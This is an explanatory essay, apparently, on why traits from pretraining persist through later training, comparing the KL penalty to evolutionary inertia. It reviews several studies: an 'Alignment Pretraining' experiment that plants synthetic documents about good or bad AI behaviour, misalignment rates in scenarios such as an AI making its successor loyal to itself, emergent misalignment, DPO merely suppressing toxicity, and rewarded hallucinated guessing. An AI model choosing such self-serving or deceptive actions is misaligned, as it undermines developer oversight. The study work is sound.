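$Q(a)$ is the long-run probability that the population has genotype $a$, and $F(a)$ is that genotype's fitness. $P_0(a)$ is the neutral distribution, which mutation would produce if every genotype were equally fit. $N$ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The neutral distribution corresponds to the reference model, fitness to reward, and $2N$ to 1/β.

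The derivation assumes that mutations are rare, so nearly all individuals have the same genotype most of the time. When a mutant appears, its genotype either dies out or spreads to the whole population. Chance affects the outcome, so a slightly harmful mutation can spread in a small population. For any two genotypes $a$ and $b$, Lässig shows that the rate of replacing $a$ with $b$, divided by the rate of the reverse, equals the ratio of the two mutation rates multiplied by $e^{2N(F(b)-F(a))}$. In the long run, replacements in the two directions balance, which leads to the formula.

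Suppose that mutation alone would leave a population with genotype $a$ 90% of the time and genotype $b$ 10% of the time, and that $a$ lowers fitness by 0.001. In a population of 1,000, the exponent is −2, and the population still has $a$ 55% of the time. This matches the language model in the previous example, where c/β was also 2. In a population of 10,000, the exponent is −20, and the population has $a$ only about 0.000002% of the time. A small population is like a large β, since in both cases a variant can remain common even though it lowers fitness or reward.

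The trade-off is also the same. If we replace reward with fitness and β with $1/(2N)$, the earlier proof shows that $Q$ maximises average fitness minus $1/(2N)$ times its KL divergence from the neutral distribution. Sella and Hirsh use the name "free fitness" for a function that expresses this trade-off between selection and chance. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* describes Sella and Hirsh's result as a distribution in which population size acts as inverse temperature, multiplied by a factor that depends on mutation.

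Lässig also uses the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms shows that $\ln(Q/P_0)$ equals $2NF$ plus a constant, so comparing real sequences with neutral ones shows how strongly selection favours the real ones. Among the sites where one regulatory protein binds to *E. coli* DNA, the strongest have $2NF$ around 10. The same calculation works for a policy that has converged under a KL penalty. If a trait fell from 90% to 55% at β = 0.1, its log-odds fell by 2, which implies that the trait lowers reward by 0.2. We can check this by scoring matched answers with and without the trait. If the measured difference were 0.02, the penalty alone could not explain the trait's final frequency, because a difference that small would have left it at 88%.

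*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* criticises the biological side of the parallel. It compares Sella and Hirsh's model to the theory of an ideal gas, because the model ignores interactions between mutations. It also argues that population size can stand in for inverse temperature only if the environment stays fixed. The objection about interactions does not seem to apply to Lässig's version, which allows any fitness function over whole genotypes. The point about the environment also applies to RL, where changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect as changing β.

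A more important difference between the two formulas is that the neutral distribution describes what mutation tends to produce, not what the population's ancestors were like. Once a population reaches this long-run state, its starting genotype no longer matters. The formula therefore supports the mathematics of the KL penalty, but it is not an example of phylogenetic inertia. A reference model is unusual because it is both the starting point of training and the distribution towards which the penalty keeps pulling the policy.

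### Where the comparison breaks down

Iyad Rahwan and colleagues applied biological categories to machines in *Machine behaviour* (2019), where they proposed studying AI systems with the four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour: its mechanism, development, function and evolutionary history. Similar questions apply to inertia in evolution and in RL, but the inertia has different causes in each.

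Pienaar and colleagues argue that selection is strong enough, and genetic variation plentiful enough, that adaptation to a fixed optimum would look instantaneous on timescales longer than a few hundred generations. They attribute half-lives of millions of years to optima that keep moving. Long half-lives may also occur because a trait belongs to a network of traits that must change together in small steps. Neural networks are roughly similar, since the same weights serve many behaviours. The scoring rule usually stays the same during an RL run, however, so a moving optimum can't explain why a habit lasts. The nearest biological case may be a trait under very weak selection with a fixed optimum, such as the stability of some proteins. Pienaar and colleagues warn that the usual interpretation of the model can be misleading in such cases.

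Mutations also arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection then favours some of them, whereas a gradient step changes all of a model's weights at once in a direction that should raise reward. This makes RL more directed than evolution, although it still needs variation among the model's own samples to determine that direction.

Biologists estimate α from many related species, while a developer may have only one line of models. Small samples are a problem even in biology. Grabowski and colleagues simulated traits that wandered at random with no optimum, and tested whether the data appeared to come from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. With 25 species, the test wrongly favoured that process in up to 16% of runs. In the worst case, only 2% of runs led to a clear error when the researchers also considered the estimated half-life and its uncertainty. Still, the test's unreliability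 with 25 species is a reason not to infer half-lives from a handful of models. Lines of models can also merge. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on answers from several specialist models, so it has more than one parent and doesn't fit on a simple family tree.

Finally, developers choose β, so they can read its value in a configuration file and change it, while biologists have to infer the strength of phylogenetic inertia from its effects. If a KL penalty preserves an unwanted behaviour, that behaviour is partly a result of the developers' choice of β.

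### Does inertia explain anything?

In 1993, the biologist Mary McKitrick asked in the title of a review whether phylogenetic constraint has any explanatory power. The worry is that "inertia" may only be another name for a trait's persistence. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that a family tree records descent but doesn't restrict or direct later evolution. Only something physical, such as development or selection, can do that, so treating ancestry itself as a constraint confuses a pattern with a process.

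*Phylogenetic constraints, conservatism, and convergence shape three‐dimensional variation in flower morphology* (Artuso, Gamisch et al., 2026) reports scans of flowers from 111 orchid species from Madagascar and sorts them into three shapes. It estimates a 94% probability that the species' common ancestor, which lived about 12.7 million years ago, had closed flowers, and most species in one branch still do. The paper notes that a shape can persist because genes and development make change difficult, or because pollinators have continued to favour it. Both explanations predict flowers that resemble the ancestor's, so the resemblance alone doesn't distinguish between them.

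The same objection applies to calling a model's habit "inherited" without explaining further. But a model's ancestor, the reference model, still exists, at least for the developer, who can load it and sample from it. Artuso and colleagues had to infer the ancestral flower from living species, and their method could not determine the flower's shape at several points in the family tree. If 30% of 1,000 answers sampled from the reference model show a trait, the standard error is only about 1.5 percentage points. The developer can also repeat the training from the reference model with one condition changed. Biologists cannot repeat the evolution of the vertebrate eye in this way.

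A KL penalty is also a known process, not just a pattern. Given β, c and the inherited frequency, the formula predicts how common a trait will be, and that prediction can be shown to be wrong. Outsiders often lack these numbers, so the objection still applies to many commercial models.

### Four tests for inheritance

The log-odds equation contains everything a developer needs to vary: the penalty coefficient, the length of training, the starting point and the reward. The table gives the expected effect of changing each one on a trait whose cause is unknown. These effects are expected if training tests the trait and the network can change it without changing other traits.

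| Change | Penalty holds the trait, run has converged | Run has barely begun to change the trait | Reward favours the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β, same number of steps | Falls | Barely changes | Rises |
| More steps, same β | Barely changes | Falls | Stays or rises |
| Less of the trait in the pretraining data | Falls | Falls | May fall slightly |
| A grader indifferent to the trait | Rises to its inherited frequency | Rises slightly | Falls to its inherited frequency |

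Varying β is the most direct test of the penalty, but it needs a long run. For the trait that starts at 90% and lowers reward by 0.2, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 would eventually lower the final frequency from 55% to 14%. After 1,000 steps, however, the frequency would be 65%, compared with 72% at the original β. A developer who stopped there could conclude that the penalty hardly mattered. Halving β also doubles the half-life, so the run with the weaker penalty needs twice as many steps to get equally close to its final state.

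Longer training shows whether a trait's frequency is still falling or has settled. A level frequency does not prove that the penalty is responsible, because the reward might favour the trait or the policy might never sample an alternative. Under plain policy gradient, a trait at 99% also falls so slowly at first that its frequency can look level. It is therefore best to lengthen runs both with and without the penalty.

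Changing the pretraining data tests whether the habit depends on ancestry. With a KL penalty, the formula predicts that the final log-odds should change by the same amount as the reference model's log-odds. If new data lowered the inherited frequency from 90% to 70%, the final frequency should fall from 55% to 24%. Without a penalty, the final frequency should approach zero over a long training run with either dataset. The developer should measure the frequency in the reference model as well as in the base model, because SFT could erase the difference before RL begins.

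This test alone can't show that the trait lowered reward. If the reward favoured the trait by 0.2, its final frequency would still depend on pretraining, though less visibly, falling from 98.5% to 94.5% after the same change of data.

Changing the reward settles that question. If the trait no longer affects the grader's score, c is zero and the penalised optimum has the trait at its inherited frequency. The trait should rise towards that frequency if it had lowered the score, and fall towards it if it had raised the score. The experiment needs several runs with different random seeds, because ordinary gradient updates can make a common trait more common even when it doesn't affect the reward. If changing the reward has no effect on the trait's frequency, the training prompts may not bring out the trait.

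### Models can be alike because their rewards were alike

Models from one family can share a habit for reasons other than their common ancestor. Pienaar and colleagues give a biological example in which crediting ancestry would have been a mistake. Fig wasps lay their eggs through the styles of fig flowers, which are narrow tubes, using an organ called an ovipositor that has to be long enough for the tube. Closely related wasps tend to have ovipositors of similar length, and an evolutionary model with one optimum for all of them gave a half-life of 6.3 million years, which looks like substantial inertia.

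They then allowed two optima, one for wasps that pollinate figs with short styles and one for wasps that pollinate figs with long styles. The estimated optima were 0.31 mm and 0.88 mm, and the half-life fell to about zero, which means the wasps were adapting to their figs with almost no lag. Related wasps had similar ovipositors because they tended to live on similar figs.

Related language models are often trained under similar conditions, just as related wasps often have similar figs. One company's models may share a base model, a reward model, training prompts and instructions for human raters. A habit that appears in all of them could come from any of these. Adding each model's reward to the analysis, as Pienaar and colleagues added each wasp's fig, could make the apparent effect of inheritance disappear.

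Unrelated models can also develop the same habit independently. Artuso and colleagues estimated that one branch of the orchids returned from open to closed flowers about ten times, so not every closed flower was inherited unchanged from the original ancestor. If models with different pretraining all flatter their users, a reward for pleasing answers could have produced the habit each time. However, their pretraining texts probably overlap, so they could also have inherited the habit from the texts they share.

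The most informative comparison would involve training each of several base models with each of several rewards. If a habit's frequency depended on the base model regardless of the reward, that would be evidence of inheritance. If it depended on the reward regardless of the base model, the similarity within a model family would be like that of the fig wasps.

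## Experiments that trace surviving traits to pretraining

Several research groups have run partial versions of this comparison, changing the pretraining data or swapping base models while keeping the later training the same. Most used supervised fine-tuning or preference training for the later stage. Such experiments can show that a behaviour depends on pretraining, but not that it survives a reward that opposes it. One study used RL with a KL penalty, but its models were small and it tracked only answer formats.

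### Answer formats after RL

In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had learned from. The pretraining text combined general mathematical documents with up to three collections of solved problems, each with its own format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary language. A text search can therefore show which collection an answer resembles.

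RL started from the base model without SFT, so a habit in the starting model could only have come from pretraining. The main runs used PPO on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The reward was one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Format affected the reward only by making correct answers more or less likely.

A 150-million-parameter model that had learned from all three collections switched to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the questions, when its accuracy also rose most. Almost no other format remained when β was 0.001. Raising β to 0.01 left some answers in ordinary language, though TinyGSM still dominated and the final accuracy was about the same. The stronger penalty also preserved some variety. The share of questions that the model got right at least once in 64 attempts held steady, but it fell slightly by the end of training under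 the weaker penalty.

The formula for a trait's odds fits this result if the network can't predict which of its answers will be correct. If it could, the best policy would keep all the correct answers in their original proportions, and a format would become less common only because fewer of its answers were correct. A small model can more easily change how often it uses each format than predict which answers will be correct, in which case the reward for each format is effectively its average accuracy. Suppose two formats start out equally common, and one is correct 2 percentage points less often. Its share would fall to 12% at β = 0.01 and to almost zero at β = 0.001.

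Under GRPO, the model still converged on TinyGSM at the same β of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because their PPO code subtracts the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code adds it to the loss. These two versions have different gradients and different optima.

RL also made some habits more uniform even though they could hardly have affected the reward. One model had been trained only on TinyGSM, whose functions begin with a copy of the question in quotation marks. Before RL, the model used both single and double quotation marks. During RL it settled on one kind, although Python treats them alike. Ordinary gradient updates should have this effect on a neutral trait when one variant starts out more common.

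Expert iteration preserved more of the original mixture than PPO did. In each round, the model answers each question 64 times, and SFT on the correct answers produces a new model. That model generates the answers for the next round, but SFT always starts from the base model. After three rounds, the preference for one format was still mild. Accuracy was also lower, with a model pretrained on eight passes through TinyGSM staying below 45%, compared with 60% after PPO.

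### A less accurate format that took over

Two of the 150-million-parameter models provide the clearest example of an inherited trait that seems to lower reward. Both were pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight.

The four-pass model began RL with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. PPO reversed this preference within one pass through the questions, and the model settled on TinyGSM. The eight-pass model began with a similar split, and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate, but it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format almost exclusively. Its accuracy dropped as that format took over, fell further near the end of training, and finished below the four-pass model's. With GRPO, each model settled on the same format as with PPO, and the eight-pass model's accuracy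 collapsed without recovering.

The second condition for persistence seems to hold here, since more of the format in pretraining led to more of it after RL. But a format's frequency at the start of RL is not enough to predict the outcome, because two models with similar starting frequencies and the same scoring rule ended with opposite formats. Pretraining must also have changed something else that affected the result, such as how easily RL could improve each format.

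The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation. At β = 0.001, a lead of 62 to 28 is worth 0.001 × ln(62/28), or about 0.0008 points of reward, so the penalty could offset only an accuracy gap of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Zhao and colleagues also report that removing the penalty gave similar performance for all their pretraining mixtures. The zero-penalty runs they plot alongside this statement use two other mixtures, so the plots don't show which format the eight-pass model would choose without a penalty, though the small β suggests that removing it would make little difference.

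The main reason for doubt is that Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, while the reward came from its training questions. OpenMathInstruct1's problems and solutions were generated from those training questions too. After eight passes, the model may have partly memorised the solutions, so the OpenMathInstruct1 format could have earned more reward during training while doing worse on the test. The reward would then have favoured that trait. Comparing the two formats' accuracy on the training questions would show whether it did.

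Accuracy at the start of RL also does not always predict which format will eventually earn more reward. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections moved to ordinary language, although this was its least common format and TinyGSM was more accurate at first. It finished with higher accuracy than the smaller model trained on the same data. The model may be able to improve more in a format that is less accurate at the start. The eight-pass model shows no sign of such an improvement on the test questions.

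### Swapping fine-tuning data between models

*Echo Chamber* varied the pretraining data but kept the same questions and scoring rule in its main RL runs. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data, a design they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of example answers: Tulu-2, which contains conversations, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. OLMo had originally been fine-tuned on Tulu-2, and T5 on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on each collection with three random seeds, producing 12 models. If a trait comes from the fine-tuning data, it should move with the data when the models swap collections, but it should stay with the model if it comes from the base model.

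The fine-tuning was supervised (SFT), with no reward and no KL penalty. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added weights.

The traits were 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, the researchers ask a model what percentage of some resource to allocate to a project. In a second version, they first ask whether the amount should be more than 74%. If the model then chooses a higher percentage than in the first version, it shows the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human error.

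Some biases clearly followed the base model. One test measures how much a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgement of whether an argument is valid. OLMo's average score was −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after training on Flan, while T5's averages were 0.08 and 0.10. Other biases varied so much between seeds that the results don't show where they came from. On a test of preference for the status quo, three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

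To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. Models with the same base averaged 1.18 units apart, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models with the same fine-tuning data averaged 1.24 units apart, compared with 1.28 for models with different data. When they used a clustering algorithm to split the models into two groups based on more detailed scores, the groups matched the two base models with two exceptions.

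Itzhak and colleagues report a Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the variation between groups of models with the variation inside them. They do not say what share of the variation in bias scores comes from pretraining, but a rough estimate from their values is that the base model accounts for about 20% of it and the fine-tuning data for about 13%. Dividing the models into two groups at random would account for about 9%. Pretraining therefore matters more than the choice of fine-tuning data, but most of the variation is associated with neither. Their conclusion that pretraining is the main source of these biases is fair as a ranking of the two, though it may suggest a larger effect than they found.

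Besides their pretraining text, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size, either of which could affect their biases. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are much more alike, and a check on six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from them gave the same ranking. Because these models were fine-tuned without LoRA, the check also shows that the result does not depend on it.

At least one of these biases appeared during fine-tuning. On the test of believable conclusions, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored almost zero (0.04 and −0.03), while their developers' own fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. The base model influenced the direction of the bias. Pretraining can thus determine how a model responds to later training without giving it the trait beforehand. A test that measures only how often the base model shows the trait would miss this kind of inheritance.

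### Planting descriptions of AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* tests more directly whether a particular disposition comes from pretraining. Researchers at Geodesic and elsewhere trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. They varied how much of this text was about AI and how the AI systems in it behaved. They also trained some models on synthetic documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

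All the models then went through the same SFT on about 2 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), with no RL stage. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Like RL with a KL penalty, it uses a reference model and a coefficient β, and in theory it has the same optimum. But it is not on-policy, because it learns from a fixed set of answers.

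The main test gave the models 2,671 scenarios, each with two actions to choose from, one aligned with the developers' wishes and one misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after SFT and DPO. In both cases the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

| Pretraining mixture | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
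|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary text, bad AI behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary text, bad AI behaviour added in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary text, bad AI behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Ordinary text, good AI behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Ordinary text, good AI behaviour added in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% |
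| Ordinary text, good AI behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Text about AI removed, good AI behaviour added throughout | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Text about AI removed, good AI behaviour added in midtraining | 2.3% | 17.5% |
| Text about AI removed, good AI behaviour added at the end | 2.8% | 14.5% |

Every model trained on text about good AI behaviour remained much less misaligned than the model trained only on ordinary text. The effect also extended to 1,503 scenarios for which the researchers had written no synthetic documents. After SFT and DPO, the model trained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 38.8% of these scenarios, compared with 9.6% for the model trained on text about good behaviour throughout pretraining.

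When the good examples came late, they had a larger effect on the base model, but less of it survived. Measured in log-odds, about 77% of the initial gap between each model and the ordinary one remained when the examples came throughout pretraining, 40% when they came only in midtraining, and 32% when they came only at the end. Spreading the examples throughout pretraining may make the disposition more durable, but that model also saw about ten times as many synthetic tokens, so timing may not be the reason.

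The results for bad behaviour were less consistent. When the bad examples came late, the models remained slightly more misaligned than the ordinary one. When they came throughout pretraining, the model finished with a misalignment rate of 26.8%, well below the ordinary model's 41.0%. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. That model's misalignment rate had already dropped early in midtraining, while its training data still contained the same proportion of bad examples, and the researchers could not explain why. They trained only one model for each mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

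The ordinary model's score is also hard to interpret. A model that picked between the two options at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. A model that always picked the first option would too, because the test averages over both orders. The ordinary model had the strongest preference for one position of any model in the study, so its score of 44.7% may partly reflect weak preferences about the scenarios. The low rates after reading good examples are better evidence of a disposition, since random choice could not produce them.

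These dispositions survived training that hardly targeted them. The safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic content, not an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers. *Alignment Pretraining* gives this mismatch as the reason misalignment sometimes rose slightly. The synthetic documents also made the base models score differently on questionnaires measuring narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, but later training removed most of the difference. Pretraining on good examples also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. There is no evidence that the planted dispositions would survive training that opposed them.

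### Removal and suppression

Measuring how often a trait appears can't show whether training has removed the trait or only suppressed it. A trait is removed if the network can't produce it without relearning it, and suppressed if the network still can but rarely does on the test prompts. A suppressed trait could return with an unusual prompt or a little more training.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT2-medium, a small, older model that sometimes continues a sentence with insults or obscenities. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity, then used it to find the 128 sets of weights, called value vectors, that most resembled the classifier's direction for toxicity. When one of these vectors is active, it raises the probability of particular words, many of them offensive.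 Subtracting just one of these vectors during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that the vectors help to cause the toxic output.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

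DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. But the toxic vectors were less active, because many tiny changes in different layers had combined to shift the network's internal activity away from the patterns that trigger them. When Lee and colleagues reactivated the vectors with a simple intervention, the toxic behaviour returned.

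This is good evidence of suppression in one small model, mainly because the specific parts that promote toxic words were still present and still worked. Small changes in weights would not establish suppression on their own, because they can alter behaviour a great deal, and *RL's Razor* found that the distance weights move is a poor predictor of forgetting. DPO also left a good deal of toxicity, so the model kept some of the behaviour as well as the means to produce more. It is an open question whether the same is true of large models after long RL runs.

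Similarly, the models in *Echo Chamber* stopped using some answer formats but may still have been able to use them. One test would be to start an answer with the opening line of a TinyGSM function and see whether the model could still complete it correctly.

### Does pretraining pull models back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return models to their original behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. If they are right, suppression matters more.

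Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that assigns high probability to a piece of text can encode it in fewer bits, so learning to predict a dataset is equivalent to learning to compress it. Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses three datasets together: a large one for pretraining, $D_1$, a smaller one for alignment, $D_2$, and a still smaller one for some later fine-tuning, $D_3$. Their theorem describes what happens as $D_3$ grows:

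$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, after adjusting for the scale of each dataset. Θ means the two sides are proportional up to a bounded factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little new data worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force. The result assumes that $k$ is very large, $l$ is very small, and a few patterns account for most of each dataset.

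The theorem concerns a model that fits several fixed datasets at once, so it does not model RL with a KL penalty, which has no dataset of target answers, only scores for answers that the policy samples. The size of the pretraining data also does not appear in the formula for the penalised optimum. If two reference models give the same probabilities, a penalty protects their behaviours equally, even if one learned from ten times as much text. A KL penalty does pull the policy back towards its reference, but only because developers add the penalty.

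Even for ordinary fine-tuning, the theorem leaves out the order in which a model sees its data. *Alignment Pretraining* shows that order can matter a great deal. A base model that saw around 5.5 billion tokens about bad AI behaviour, spread throughout training, had a misalignment rate of 50.8%. With only half a billion such tokens, placed at the end, the rate was 73.5%.

The experiments by Ji and colleagues all used SFT and do not depend on the theorem. To test what they call resistance, they fine-tuned a base model, saved copies at three points, and collected answers from each copy. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training towards the earlier copy gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B trained on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the last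 copy to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the last. Some other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

Ji and colleagues conclude that models move back towards pretraining more easily than away from it. However, the target answers differ between the two directions. If earlier copies write more predictable text, any model would reach a lower loss on that text, whether or not the model resists change. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers would make the comparison fairer.

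Their test of rebound is more convincing. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on more positive examples did better at first, but a small number of negative examples made them worse than the others. The decline was steep, then levelled off. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

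The models with more positive training ended up lower, which a higher starting point alone should not cause. But the fall may not be a return to pretraining, because the negative examples directly taught the opposite behaviour. Practice with film reviews or safety questions may instead have made the models quicker to learn anything about those topics, good or bad. That would also fit the model in *Alignment Pretraining* that read about bad behaviour throughout pretraining and then became less misaligned than the ordinary one. Training on unrelated data after the positive examples would separate the two explanations. If behaviour still moved back towards the base model's, new lessons about that behaviour could not be the cause.

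A similar test could show whether RL removed a trait or only suppressed it. Once RL has made the trait rare, developers could fine-tune the model on a few examples of it and measure how quickly it returns. They would need to compare this with a model that never learned the trait, perhaps because its pretraining text left it out. If the trait returns much faster in the model that once had it, RL only suppressed it.

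### Traits and what remained of them

The table lists the main traits from these experiments. Only the first four rows involve RL, all with a weak KL penalty.

| Trait | Origin | Later training | What remained | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats other than TinyGSM, in a 150M model | Solved problems in pretraining | PPO, β = 0.001 or 0.01 | Almost nothing at 0.001; some ordinary language at 0.01 | Zhao and colleagues |
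| OpenMathInstruct1 format, after four passes | Solved problems in pretraining | PPO | Fell from 62% as TinyGSM took over | Zhao and colleagues |
| OpenMathInstruct1 format, after eight passes | Solved problems in pretraining | PPO | Grew to almost all answers, with lower test accuracy | Zhao and colleagues |
| Mixed use of quotation marks | Solved problems in pretraining | PPO | One kind took over | Zhao and colleagues |
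| Patterns of cognitive bias | Base model, including its architecture | SFT | Base model accounts for about 20% of the variation | Itzhak and colleagues |
| Low misalignment | Good AI behaviour throughout pretraining | SFT and DPO | 9.2% before, 12.4% after | *Alignment Pretraining* |
| High misalignment | Bad AI behaviour throughout pretraining | SFT and DPO | 50.8% before, 26.8% after | *Alignment Pretraining* |
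| High misalignment | Bad AI behaviour at the end of pretraining | SFT and DPO | 73.5% before, 47.5% after | *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Toxic continuations | GPT2-medium's pretraining | DPO | Score fell from 0.453 to 0.208; the toxic vectors remained | Lee and colleagues |

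## Whether hallucination is inherited or rewarded

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Models still hallucinate after RL, but hallucination counts as a persistent trait from pretraining only if it lowers reward. Many scoring rules reward it, even though users and developers don't want it.

Factual errors need to be treated separately from invented answers to questions that have no answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a factual error. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

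A factual error of this sort occurs when the model doesn't know the fact and answers anyway. RL on other questions can't teach it Kalai's birthday, but it can change whether the model guesses or abstains, so guessing is the trait that might persist.

### Why pretraining produces factual errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They do this by turning the model into a classifier that judges whether statements are true. Let $V$ be the set of true statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the rest are random false ones. If the classifier gets a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them wrong, the share of the model's own output that is false satisfies

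$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training distribution above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the false statements. Each of these $f|E|$ statements has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model produces them with a total probability of at least $f$. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects true statements that make up a fraction $g$ of the text. A calibrated model then puts about $g$ of its output at or below the $1/|E|$ threshold. True statements make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest must be false. Adding the two amounts of false output gives the bound, since $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the average of $f$ and $g$.

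Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training would do that.

For birthdays and other facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on how many facts appear only once. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of items seen once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With probability of at least 99%,

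$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and perfect calibration, at least 19% of the model's responses will be false. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model would do about this well, with an error rate of roughly 20%, so the bound is nearly tight.

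The theorem allows the training text to include "I don't know", and a model that matches the text will abstain about as often as such statements appear in it. People seldom write about a stranger's birthday just to say that they don't know it, so the model presumably inherits a low rate of abstaining.

"True" has a narrow meaning in this theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The newer version separates valid statements from errors but assumes all the training text is valid. Real text contains falsehoods that a model can copy, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

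The theorem also applies only to models that remain calibrated, so it explains where errors come from but not why they would survive later training. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but less so after RL, so later training can produce a model the theorem doesn't cover.

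Later training can also fix some errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from the same base model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### When a KL penalty could preserve guessing

Suppose the reference model abstains on 1% of the questions it can't answer. The formula for a trait's odds under a KL penalty then implies that the reward for abstaining must exceed the reward for guessing by β × ln 99 before the best policy abstains half the time. That gap is 0.46 points at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.001. If the gap were only 0.2 at β = 0.1, the best policy would still guess 93% of the time. The guessing would then be inherited in the full sense, since it would persist even though the reward favoured abstaining.

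(These figures use the average reward of a guess, which suits questions outside the training set. On a question that training repeats, the policy might learn the right answer instead.)

Inheritance through a KL penalty therefore requires a fairly large β and a reward that favours abstaining, but not by much.

### Why guessing often earns more

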